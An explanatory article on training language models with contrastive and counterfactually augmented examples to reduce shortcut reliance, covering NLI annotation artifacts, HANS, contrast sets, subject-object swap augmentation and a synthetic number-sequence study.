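# Training language models on contrastive examples to make them less brittle

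## Shortcuts, contrastive examples and how robustness is measured

Training on contrastive examples is a method for making language models less brittle. A brittle model scores well on test data that resemble its training data, but fails on other inputs that a person would find no harder. A common cause is a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The method edits copies of existing examples so that the shortcut no longer works, then adds them to the training set. Most of the early experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and mainly use BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it.

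Such models learn a task in two stages. In pretraining, a network adjusts millions of numerical parameters until it can fill in missing words across a large body of text. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of labelled examples, each an input x with its correct label y. The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss on one example is −log p(y | x), which is close to zero when the correct label gets a probability near 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. An optimiser then moves the parameters a small step in a direction that lowers the average loss. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used typical settings for BERT and RoBERTa, with three passes through the data, 32 examples per step, and a learning rate (which sets the size of the step) of 0.00002.

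The training loss doesn't distinguish a right answer based on the meaning of the text from one based on a shortcut. If a shortcut works on most of the training examples, relying on it lowers the loss, and only the examples where it fails push the model away from it. How much the model relies on the shortcut therefore depends heavily on how many of those examples there are.

### How shortcuts get into a dataset

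Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it, meaning that the hypothesis might or might not be true. The two main datasets in the early work are SNLI (2015), whose premises are mostly photo captions, and MNLI (2018), which covers several genres. For both, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

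People who write such sentences quickly and for pay fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced some of these habits to the example in the SNLI guidelines. Its premise had two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, the sample neutral sentence gave the dogs a purpose (catching a stick), and the sample contradiction put the pets on a couch. In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and purpose clauses with neutral. Contradictions often contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The plainest cues are the negations "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", which all signal contradiction. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words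 are neutral.

To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, with the premises hidden. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly and 53.9% of MNLI's, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3% and 35.4%. The classifier can't draw an inference without the premise, so its whole margin over guessing comes from shortcuts. They then split each test set into the examples this classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. DIIN, a strong NLI model at the time, scored 93.4% on the first part of SNLI and 72.7% on the second. DIIN relied heavily on the shortcuts, but it had also learned something else, since 72.7% is far above chance.

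Using expert writers does not solve the problem. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar clues in a clinical dataset written by physicians, including contradictions that said the patient was healthy. Dataset builders now check for such clues routinely. The Hebrew benchmark in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) uses rules to turn entailed sentences into contradictions. Its builders dropped six rules, including verb negation, because a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could detect the contradictions those rules produced.

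Another NLI shortcut is to predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Such hypotheses are usually entailed, but "The dog that chased the cat fell asleep" contains every word of "The cat fell asleep" and does not entail it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn a second shortcut about negation to handle them.

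The other task that recurs in this literature is classifying film reviews, usually from IMDb, as positive or negative. Here the shortcuts come from the films' subject matter. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that simple classifiers treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, though neither word expresses a judgment of the film. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but can fail elsewhere. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain that this happens when a third factor, here the film's genre, affects the words of the text and is also correlated with the label in the training data, but not necessarily in other data. A word like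 "dull" is a robust feature because it counts against a film regardless of who collects the reviews.

A model does not necessarily use a spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for this directly. It searched MNLI for surface features correlated with a label, such as "never" with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), used a language model to edit out each feature without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten features, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One feature with an odds ratio of about 10 had no reliable effect on either model. On two film-review datasets, the same procedure found no exploited features in BERT, but the candidates there were sentiment words, which are relevant to the task, so it did not test whether BERT relies on genre words.

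Large language models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, still use these cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new NLI items from text that appeared after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without the known cues, and deleted all the nouns. Eight current models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. When they instead deleted function words, including negations, all seven models tested kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the cue-free items. The eight models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw the inference as well as exploit the cues. A high score on a dataset that rewards both could come from either.

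### Contrastive examples

Deleting the examples that a shortcut solves can create a new shortcut, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves mostly entailments and neutrals among the examples with that word, so it becomes a cue against contradiction. Deletion also discards good evidence, such as the valid inference from "dog" to "animal". The problem is the imbalance across the dataset rather than any single example. They concluded that a better solution would balance the cues across the labels, and contrastive examples are one way to do this.

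A contrastive example is a copy of an existing example, called the seed example, with a small, deliberate edit and a label that is correct after the edit. A label-flipping edit changes the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too. For example, the premise "The museum opens every day except Monday" entails the hypothesis "The museum opens on Tuesdays". Changing "Tuesdays" to "Mondays" changes the label to contradiction, although nearly every word is the same. A label-preserving edit should not affect the model's answer, because the correct answer stays the same. "This horror film bored me from start to finish" is still a negative review when "horror" becomes "romantic".

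Feder and colleagues connect the two kinds of contrastive example with two requirements for a model. Sensitivity means the prediction changes when the label does. Invariance means the prediction f stays the same when only an irrelevant property z changes, so f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for any two values z and z′. To encourage invariance, training can include a penalty proportional to |f(x(z)) − f(x(z′))| as well as the edited copies.

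Adding label-flipping edits to the training data can remove a shortcut by balancing how often a word appears with each label. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 training reviews, 90 negative and 10 positive. A model that guesses "negative" whenever it sees the word is right 90% of the time. If each of the 100 reviews is rewritten to reverse its verdict but keep "horror", the rewrites add 90 positive and 10 negative reviews. The combined set then has 100 of each, and the word no longer predicts the label. A robust feature still predicts the label after the same edits. If "dull" appears in 30 negative reviews and no positive ones, a rewriter has to remove the word to reverse the verdict, so the count stays at 30 to 0. Researchers call the combined training set counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

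Training needs both the original and the rewritten reviews. In the rewritten reviews alone, "horror" appears 10 times in negative reviews and 90 times in positive ones, which creates the opposite shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite film reviews in this way. As predicted, "horror" and "romantic" had large weights in classifiers trained on either set alone, but not in classifiers trained on both.

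The arithmetic holds only if rewriters leave the cue in place and every review is rewritten. Real data meet these conditions only in part. If rewriters keep "horror" in only half of their rewrites, the totals become 95 negative and 55 positive, so 63% of the reviews containing the word are still negative. If there are 900 negative and 100 positive "horror" reviews and only a tenth of them are rewritten, the totals become 910 and 190, and guessing "negative" is still right 83% of the time. Rewriters can also introduce cues of their own. Feder and colleagues give the example of annotators who must rewrite NLI examples without negation and may settle on some other giveaway.

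General data augmentation adds new wordings of an example and keeps its label. Paraphrasing rewords the example, and back-translation does the same by machine-translating it into another language and back. Paraphrasing each of the 100 "horror" reviews once, with the word left in, changes the count from 90 and 10 to 180 and 20, so the shortcut works exactly as well as before. A label-preserving contrastive edit also keeps the label, but it changes one property, such as the genre, chosen because it is a suspected cue.

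Adversarial examples are roughly the opposite of label-flipping edits. An attacker alters an input until a particular model's output changes even though the correct answer does not, so the example shows a weakness of that model. Someone writing a contrastive example starts from the task and asks which edits would change the correct answer, or which should not.

### Four kinds of test

How robust a model appears depends on the test. An ordinary test set is a random portion of the collection that supplied the training data. It has the same patterns, such as crowdworkers' habits and an excess of negative horror-film reviews, so a model that relies on shortcuts does well on it. A challenge set consists of examples written so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built one for word overlap, called HANS. An out-of-distribution test uses data for the same task from a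 different source. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, tested their film-review classifiers on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on tweets. A contrast set consists of ordinary test examples with small edits, which usually change the label.

The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in the standard way and got 80.1% on SNLI, a respectable out-of-distribution score, but only 52.4% on HANS, where a model that always followed word overlap would get 50%. RoBERTa scored 84.3% on SNLI and 74.5% on HANS. BERT probably did much better on SNLI because it comes from the same kind of crowdsourcing as MNLI and shares many of its cues. Data from a new source reveals shortcuts only to the extent that they fail there, while a challenge set can expose only the shortcut its builders had in mind.

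### Contrast sets and consistency

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of contrast sets. It starts from a test example x, called the pivot, and considers every input x′ within a small distance ε of x, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is a sample of these neighbours, typically ones whose labels differ from the pivot's. A model is contrast consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly, and the paper's results count the pivot as a member.

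In practice, expert judgement replaces the distance ε. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own creators write the edits without seeing how any model responds, because watching a model biases the edits towards its quirks. They also doubt that rules or software can make these edits, because changing an example's correct label usually takes a system that can already perform the task. They made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about a person-week per 1,000 examples, though dependency parsing edits (which involve working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) took around fifteen minutes each. For each dataset, they ran a model at or near the best then available.

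| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether a view supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions that need counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, statements about a pair of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
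| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref, questions about who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English, attaching prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are percentages on each dataset's usual measure, so rows are not directly comparable. Every model's score fell, by between 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and 25.7 on DROP, where the edits included swapping "shortest" for "longest" and reversing the order of two events. The most telling result came from the parser, which scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. It almost never changed its prediction about whether a phrase beginning with "with" belonged to the verb or the noun before it, whatever the rest of the phrase contained.

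Edited examples might be harder for people as well as models. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the datasets by answering the questions themselves, with different people writing and answering. On the edited examples, their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Some of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore reflect harder questions, but it was more than twice as large as the human drop.

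They warn that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's line between labels is in the wrong place near that example, but a pass shows only that the model got a handful of neighbours right, out of far more than anyone could write down and label. The other three tests have the same limitation, but it is easier to forget with contrast sets because they look so demanding.

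Consistency should also be read alongside accuracy, which limits the values it can take. If a model gets a share a of the originals right and a share b of the edited copies, its consistency on pairs cannot exceed the smaller of the two or fall below a + b − 1. For BERT on IMDb, those limits are 84.2% and 78.0%, and independent errors would give 79.0%. The reported 77.8% is at the lower limit, allowing for rounding, so it adds little to the two accuracies. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, proposed "relative consistency", which compares a model's consistency with the values possible for a model of equal accuracy. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on the rewritten film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. The models' accuracy was between about 92% and 95%, and the share of pairs with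 both members right was within 0.8 points of what independent errors would produce, so pair scores on these reviews add little information about current models.

Models still fail on other kinds of edits. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edited 279 competition mathematics problems and found that every model did worse when an edit made the usual solution method inapplicable, often because the model used that method anyway. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) gives each logic question four reformulations, some of which keep the answer and some of which reverse it. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly. If the versions were equally easy and the errors independent, it would get all five versions right about 95% of the time, but it did so only 60.3% of the time. Most of the failures were on double negations and contrapositives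 ("if not Q, then not P"). OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, had almost the same base accuracy, 98.6%, but got all five versions right 96.9% of the time. Gu and Chen leave open whether training for consistency could close such gaps without reducing accuracy.

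## Sentences with subject and object swapped

"The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "the actor saw the lawyer", because the lawyer can see the actor without being seen. But a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI usually labels the pair as entailment. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this by adding a few hundred sentences with subject and object swapped to the training data. They also wanted to know whether BERT fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge of grammar or because it has that knowledge and does not use it.

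### HANS and its three heuristics

They measured success on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the challenge set by McCoy and colleagues. It targets three shortcuts, which its builders call heuristics. Each is a rule for when to predict entailment:

- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
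- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. Training on MNLI does little to discourage a model from using any of them. The MNLI training set has 1,274 examples that support the subsequence rule and 72 that contradict it, and 1,004 that support the constituent rule and 58 that contradict it.

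HANS has 30 templates, ten per heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of the ten and the wrong answer on the other five. Each template yields 1,000 sentence pairs, so half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments. The vocabulary is chosen so that every noun could plausibly perform every action, which stops a model from rejecting a hypothesis just because it is absurd ("the book read the student"). HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

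The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI behaved almost as if they always followed the heuristics. They were nearly perfect on entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on non-entailed ones. BERT, the best of the four, got 0% on subject-object swaps. HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

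BERT's score on HANS depends a good deal on random variation in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, and on all the non-entailed overlap pairs from 5% to 55%. Many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and the training data do little to favour the ones that take word order into account. Min and colleagues used these 100 runs as their baseline.

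### Two explanations and what they predict

The *representational inadequacy hypothesis* is that pretraining did not give BERT the syntactic information that HANS requires. The *missed connection hypothesis* is that BERT extracts this information from a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples showing that the information matters for inference. There was already some evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues pointed out that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling subjects from objects.

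The hypotheses make different predictions about extra training data. If BERT encodes the grammatical information but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. If BERT lacks the information, it has to learn how each construction affects inference from scratch, which should take many examples and help little with other constructions. Each hypothesis could be true for different parts of grammar.

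### How the examples were made

Min and colleagues searched MNLI for sentences whose subject and object were both full noun phrases, not pronouns. They excluded sentences with the verbs "be" and "have", as well as the noisy telephone transcripts. They then transformed the remaining sentences by inversion and passivization. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Passivization makes the sentence passive without changing its meaning.

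They also turned transformed sentences into NLI examples in two ways. The *original premise* strategy keeps the MNLI premise and replaces the hypothesis with its transformed version. Here, inversion changes the label of an entailed pair to neutral. The *transformed hypothesis* strategy discards the premise and pairs the MNLI hypothesis with its transformed version. With passivization, it produces two examples per sentence, one pairing the sentence with its passive (entailment) and one pairing it with the passive of its inversion (non-entailment).

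The choice of strategy affects whether an example contradicts the overlap heuristic. The original premise in the El Greco example is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection". It lacks the verb "contain", so the heuristic doesn't apply to the inverted hypothesis. But a sentence and its own inversion share all their words apart from small changes in verb agreement, so every such pair is a counterexample to the heuristic.

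Min and colleagues tested each strategy with 101, 405 and 1,215 added examples. They give the size of the MNLI training set as 297,000 examples, while McCoy and colleagues give 392,702. By either count, the largest addition increases the training set by less than half a percent.

The labels were somewhat noisy because a rule assigned them. The rule labeled every inverted example neutral, even though if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. Some sentences were also odd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage".

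As a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both premise and hypothesis and assigned each pair a random label. This tested whether a model could become sensitive to word order just from examples in which scrambled sentences support no reliable inference.

They ran each combination of strategy and size five times, and the most successful strategy, inversion with a transformed hypothesis, 15 times per size. But they drew each set of added examples only once, so the variation between runs does not reflect how much the results depend on which 101 or 405 sentences they picked.

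### What improved and what got worse

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% with almost every added set. On HANS, adding examples with the subject and object swapped in the hypothesis raised average accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 46% with 101 examples, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. The last two averages are higher than the best of the 100 runs without added data.

Other strategies did worse. Inversion with the original premise reached 44% at most, which is consistent with the fact that many of its examples don't contradict the heuristic. The shuffled control scored between 19% and 35%, no better than the baseline. Passivization with a transformed hypothesis reached at most 43%. Min and colleagues suggest that words such as "by" may have taught the model to attend to word order only when those words are present.

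This is how the best strategy did on each type of overlap pair, in percent:

| Type of pair and HANS example | No added data | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not entailed (heuristic wrong)** | | | | |
| Swap: "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
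| Relative clause: "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction: "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| **Entailed (heuristic right)** | | | | |
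| Prepositional phrase: "The tourists by the actor called the authors" / "The tourists called the authors" | 100 | 98 | 85 | 86 |
| Relative clause: "The actors that danced encouraged the author" / "The actors encouraged the author" | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| Conjunction: "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" / "The secretaries saw the actors" | 83 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Untangled relative clause: "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" / "The judges saw the athlete" | 98 | 94 | 74 | 76 |
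| Passive: "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |

With 405 added examples, the model handled direct swaps perfectly, even though the HANS sentences use a different vocabulary from the added examples. The model also improved on sentences with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, which the added examples were not designed to teach. Tripling the number of examples to 1,215 made little consistent difference.

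Accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, and overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. Part of the gain on non-entailed pairs therefore came from the model becoming more likely to answer "non-entailment" whatever the pair.

Comparing how often the model predicts entailment for entailed and non-entailed pairs is one way to separate the two effects. On overlap pairs, BERT without added data predicted entailment for 96% of the entailed pairs and 72% of the others, a gap of 24 points. With 1,215 added examples, the figures were 77% and 27%, a gap of 50 points, so the model had become much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. On subsequence pairs, the gap grew only from 4 to 8 points. Accuracy on the non-entailed ones rose from 5% to 23%, but most of that rise came from the general shift towards predicting "non-entailment".

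*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found a similar trade-off among fine-tuned NLI models. For every HANS heuristic, models that did better where the heuristic fails tended to do worse where it holds. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) used a different training method to make models sensitive to word order. This substantially improved accuracy on non-entailed overlap and subsequence pairs but lowered it on entailed overlap pairs.

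### Did BERT lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

Min and colleagues interpret the gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases as support for the missed connection hypothesis. A few hundred examples are unlikely to have taught BERT what a relative clause is, so it had probably learned that already. They interpret the failure on passives as representational inadequacy, meaning that pretraining may not have given BERT a good enough representation of the construction. Even adding 1,215 passivized examples left accuracy on the non-entailed passives at 1%.

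The entailed passives complicate this reading. After training on 1,215 inversions, the model predicted entailment for 87% of the non-entailed passives but only 67% of the entailed ones. A model that knew nothing about passives would treat the two alike. The inversions may have taught it a new shortcut, such as "each noun must stay on the same side of the verb". In the HANS examples above, that rule gives the right answer for swaps, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, and the wrong answer for both kinds of passive. It also gives the wrong answer for the untangled relative clauses, where "the athlete" moves from before "saw" to after it. Among the entailed types, accuracy fell most on the untangled relative clauses (22 points) and the passives (33 points), compared with 10 to 17 points for the rest.

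The rule can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", in which no noun moves to the other side of the verb. But if the model learned even part of such a rule, its improvement on other constructions is weaker evidence of abstract syntactic knowledge than it first appears, and its failure on passives is weaker evidence that BERT doesn't understand them.

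Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared models' representations of sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with those of the passive, which means the same, and the inversion, which doesn't. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, similarity depended on the form of the sentence and not on who did what to whom, whereas people's similarity ratings reflected these roles. Yet some attention heads (the components that pass information between words) captured the roles reliably, whatever the syntax. For BERT, the representation came from the special token at the start of the input, from which an NLI classifier also reads its answer. Information about roles can evidently exist inside a network and barely reach the point where the network makes its decision, much as the missed connection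 hypothesis proposes.

Strengthening a model's existing components has had only a small effect so far. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found attention heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, that help link a word to a distant gap, such as the link from "the banker" to "saw" in "the banker who the tourists saw". Multiplying these heads' activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%.

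### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Min and colleagues contrast their result with "inoculation", a diagnostic method from Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. It takes a model that does badly on a challenge set, continues its training on a small number of examples from that set, and then tests it on held-out examples from both the challenge set and the original dataset. There are three main outcomes:

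1. The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the phenomenon all along.
2. Neither score changes. The weakness probably lies in the model.
3. Accuracy on the original data falls. The two datasets may conflict, for example because one has shortcuts that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two pre-BERT NLI models, using challenge sets that others had made by altering MNLI examples. One set tested word overlap by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another tested negation by adding "and false is not true". On both sets, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap for one of the models, ESIM, with little loss on MNLI. Performance on spelling errors hardly improved.

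A set of numerical reasoning problems produced the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but lost accuracy on MNLI. The 100 examples probably didn't teach it arithmetic. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", 95% of those were neutral, and three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the problems right. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar loss for RoBERTa on inference from tables. Between 100 and 300 edited examples improved its accuracy on edited test data but reduced it on the original tests.

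Inoculation uses training examples from the same source as the test, so a model can succeed by learning the quirks of the challenge set. Min and colleagues avoided this by making their examples from MNLI sentences and testing on HANS, including on constructions they hadn't added to the training data. Their improvement on relative clauses is therefore more informative than a high score after training on HANS itself would be.

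McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples generated from HANS's 30 templates to the MNLI training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. The retrained models generally did very well on new HANS examples. To check whether the models had memorised the templates, they withheld some types of sentence from training. BERT did well on some of these, such as sentences beginning with adverbs like "certainly" and "probably". But it scored 0% on entailed passives when the training data included only non-entailed ones, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs, which later work studied on a synthetic task.

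They also tested BERT on another group's word-overlap pairs, which used comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), a construction absent from HANS. Training on HANS-like examples improved accuracy greatly on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones, probably because most HANS sentences are short. Min and colleagues later described this as generalising only to examples of similar length to those in HANS, which slightly overstates the limit. They hoped that taking their own examples from a real corpus, with more varied sentences, would make this kind of overfitting less likely.

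### How newer models do on HANS

Better pretraining helped more than the added inversions did. RoBERTa reached 74.5% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning, while BERT reached 62% with 1,215 added inversions. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts without adding sentence pairs. Their best method for HANS trains the main model alongside a simple one that is given only the suspected shortcuts, and reweights the training examples to balance those shortcuts across labels. It raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points to 78.6%.

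*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with only an instruction and no examples. Its HANS score was above the crowdworkers' 76% and below the linguists' 97%. Giving GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning alongside the text raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often, which again accounts for part of the higher HANS score.

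Smaller models and models without instruction training do much worse. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, barely above chance. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which have only learned to predict text. They did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Almost none of HANS appeared in the training text that was checked, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. The paper also found that GPT-3's was the only major model release to report results on an NLI benchmark, which is one reason HANS scores for the strongest models are scarce. Current models are considerably more capable than GPT-4o, so they would probably score higher than its 82%.

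A high MNLI score still isn't evidence that a model uses word order. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of MNLI's sentences in 2026, four open-weight models kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models, the four models kept at most 27%.

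## A synthetic task where the right rule is known

Nobody can write down the exact rule for entailment, so when an NLI model drops a shortcut, it is hard to tell what it has learned instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) avoided this problem in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* by inventing a task for which they knew both the shortcut and the intended rule. They suspected that counterexamples make a model give up a shortcut without making it adopt the intended rule.

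### The number sequences

Each input is a sequence of ten whole numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, labeled 1 or 0. The label is 1 exactly when the sequence has a property that Jha and colleagues call the strong feature. The weak feature, which is the shortcut, is that the number 2 appears somewhere in the sequence. The initial training set has 200,000 sequences, half with both features (label 1) and half with neither (label 0), so a model can label them all correctly by checking only for a 2.

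They repeated the experiment with four strong features, chosen to range from easy to hard. The examples here are shortened to five numbers:

| Strong feature | Example with label 1 | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears somewhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| The first number equals the last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
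| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The last column shows how hard it is for the network to extract the feature from its input, measured by minimum description length (MDL). Voita and Titov (2020) proposed this measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because pretrained and randomly initialised networks often score similarly on the usual test, which trains a classifier to detect a feature and reports its accuracy. MDL also counts the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

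The MDL is the number of bits a sender needs to tell a receiver which sequences have the feature, when both already have the sequences. The sender transmits the answers in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on all the answers so far and use it to compress the next block. If the classifier gave probability p to the true answer, sending that answer takes −log₂ p bits. A classifier that has learned nothing gives every answer a probability of one half, so each answer takes one bit, and the 200,000 examples that Jha and colleagues used take 200,000 bits. Detecting a 1 took only 280 bits, because the classifier was almost always right after the first few blocks. Detecting equal neighbours took more bits than sending the answers uncompressed, which can happen when the early classifiers overfit their small blocks and are confidently wrong about the next one.

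After training on all the data, though, the classifier's error was below 7.5% for every feature, so it can learn each rule when no shortcut competes with it. The classifier was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time, with about 13 million parameters and no pretraining. The test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so a model could not succeed by memorising that "12 12" means label 1.

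### Weak-only and strong-only counterexamples

A weak-only counterexample contains a 2 but lacks the strong feature, so its label is 0. A strong-only counterexample has the strong feature but no 2, so its label is 1.

For the word-overlap shortcut in NLI, a weak-only counterexample is a pair with complete overlap and no entailment, like the lawyer and the actor. Templates can produce thousands of these. A strong-only counterexample is an entailment with little overlap, such as "The lawyer bought a spaniel" and "Someone owns a dog", and a person probably has to write it. Strong-only examples may be impossible in some tasks, since any sentence with a meaning also has words that could serve as cues. Jha and colleagues classify most applied work, including the swapped sentences of Min and colleagues, as adding only weak-only examples.

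They added 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, in every combination, which makes 100 training sets for each strong feature. Four features and three runs per training set should have produced 1,200 models, but a few jobs failed and 1,191 finished. The design doesn't pair counterexamples with seed examples, so it tests the balance of the training data, not whether close pairs help.

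Each model then classified 10,000 test sequences of each of the four types: both features, neither, weak-only and strong-only.

### What the models learned

Jha and colleagues first fitted a regression across all the models, controlling for the training set's total size and label balance. Models trained on more weak-only examples were more accurate on weak-only cases (a coefficient of 0.37 for each standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of examples). Weak-only examples had no detectable effect on accuracy on strong-only cases (0.03, p = 0.25). Strong-only examples improved accuracy on strong-only cases (0.46) but slightly reduced it on weak-only cases (−0.14).

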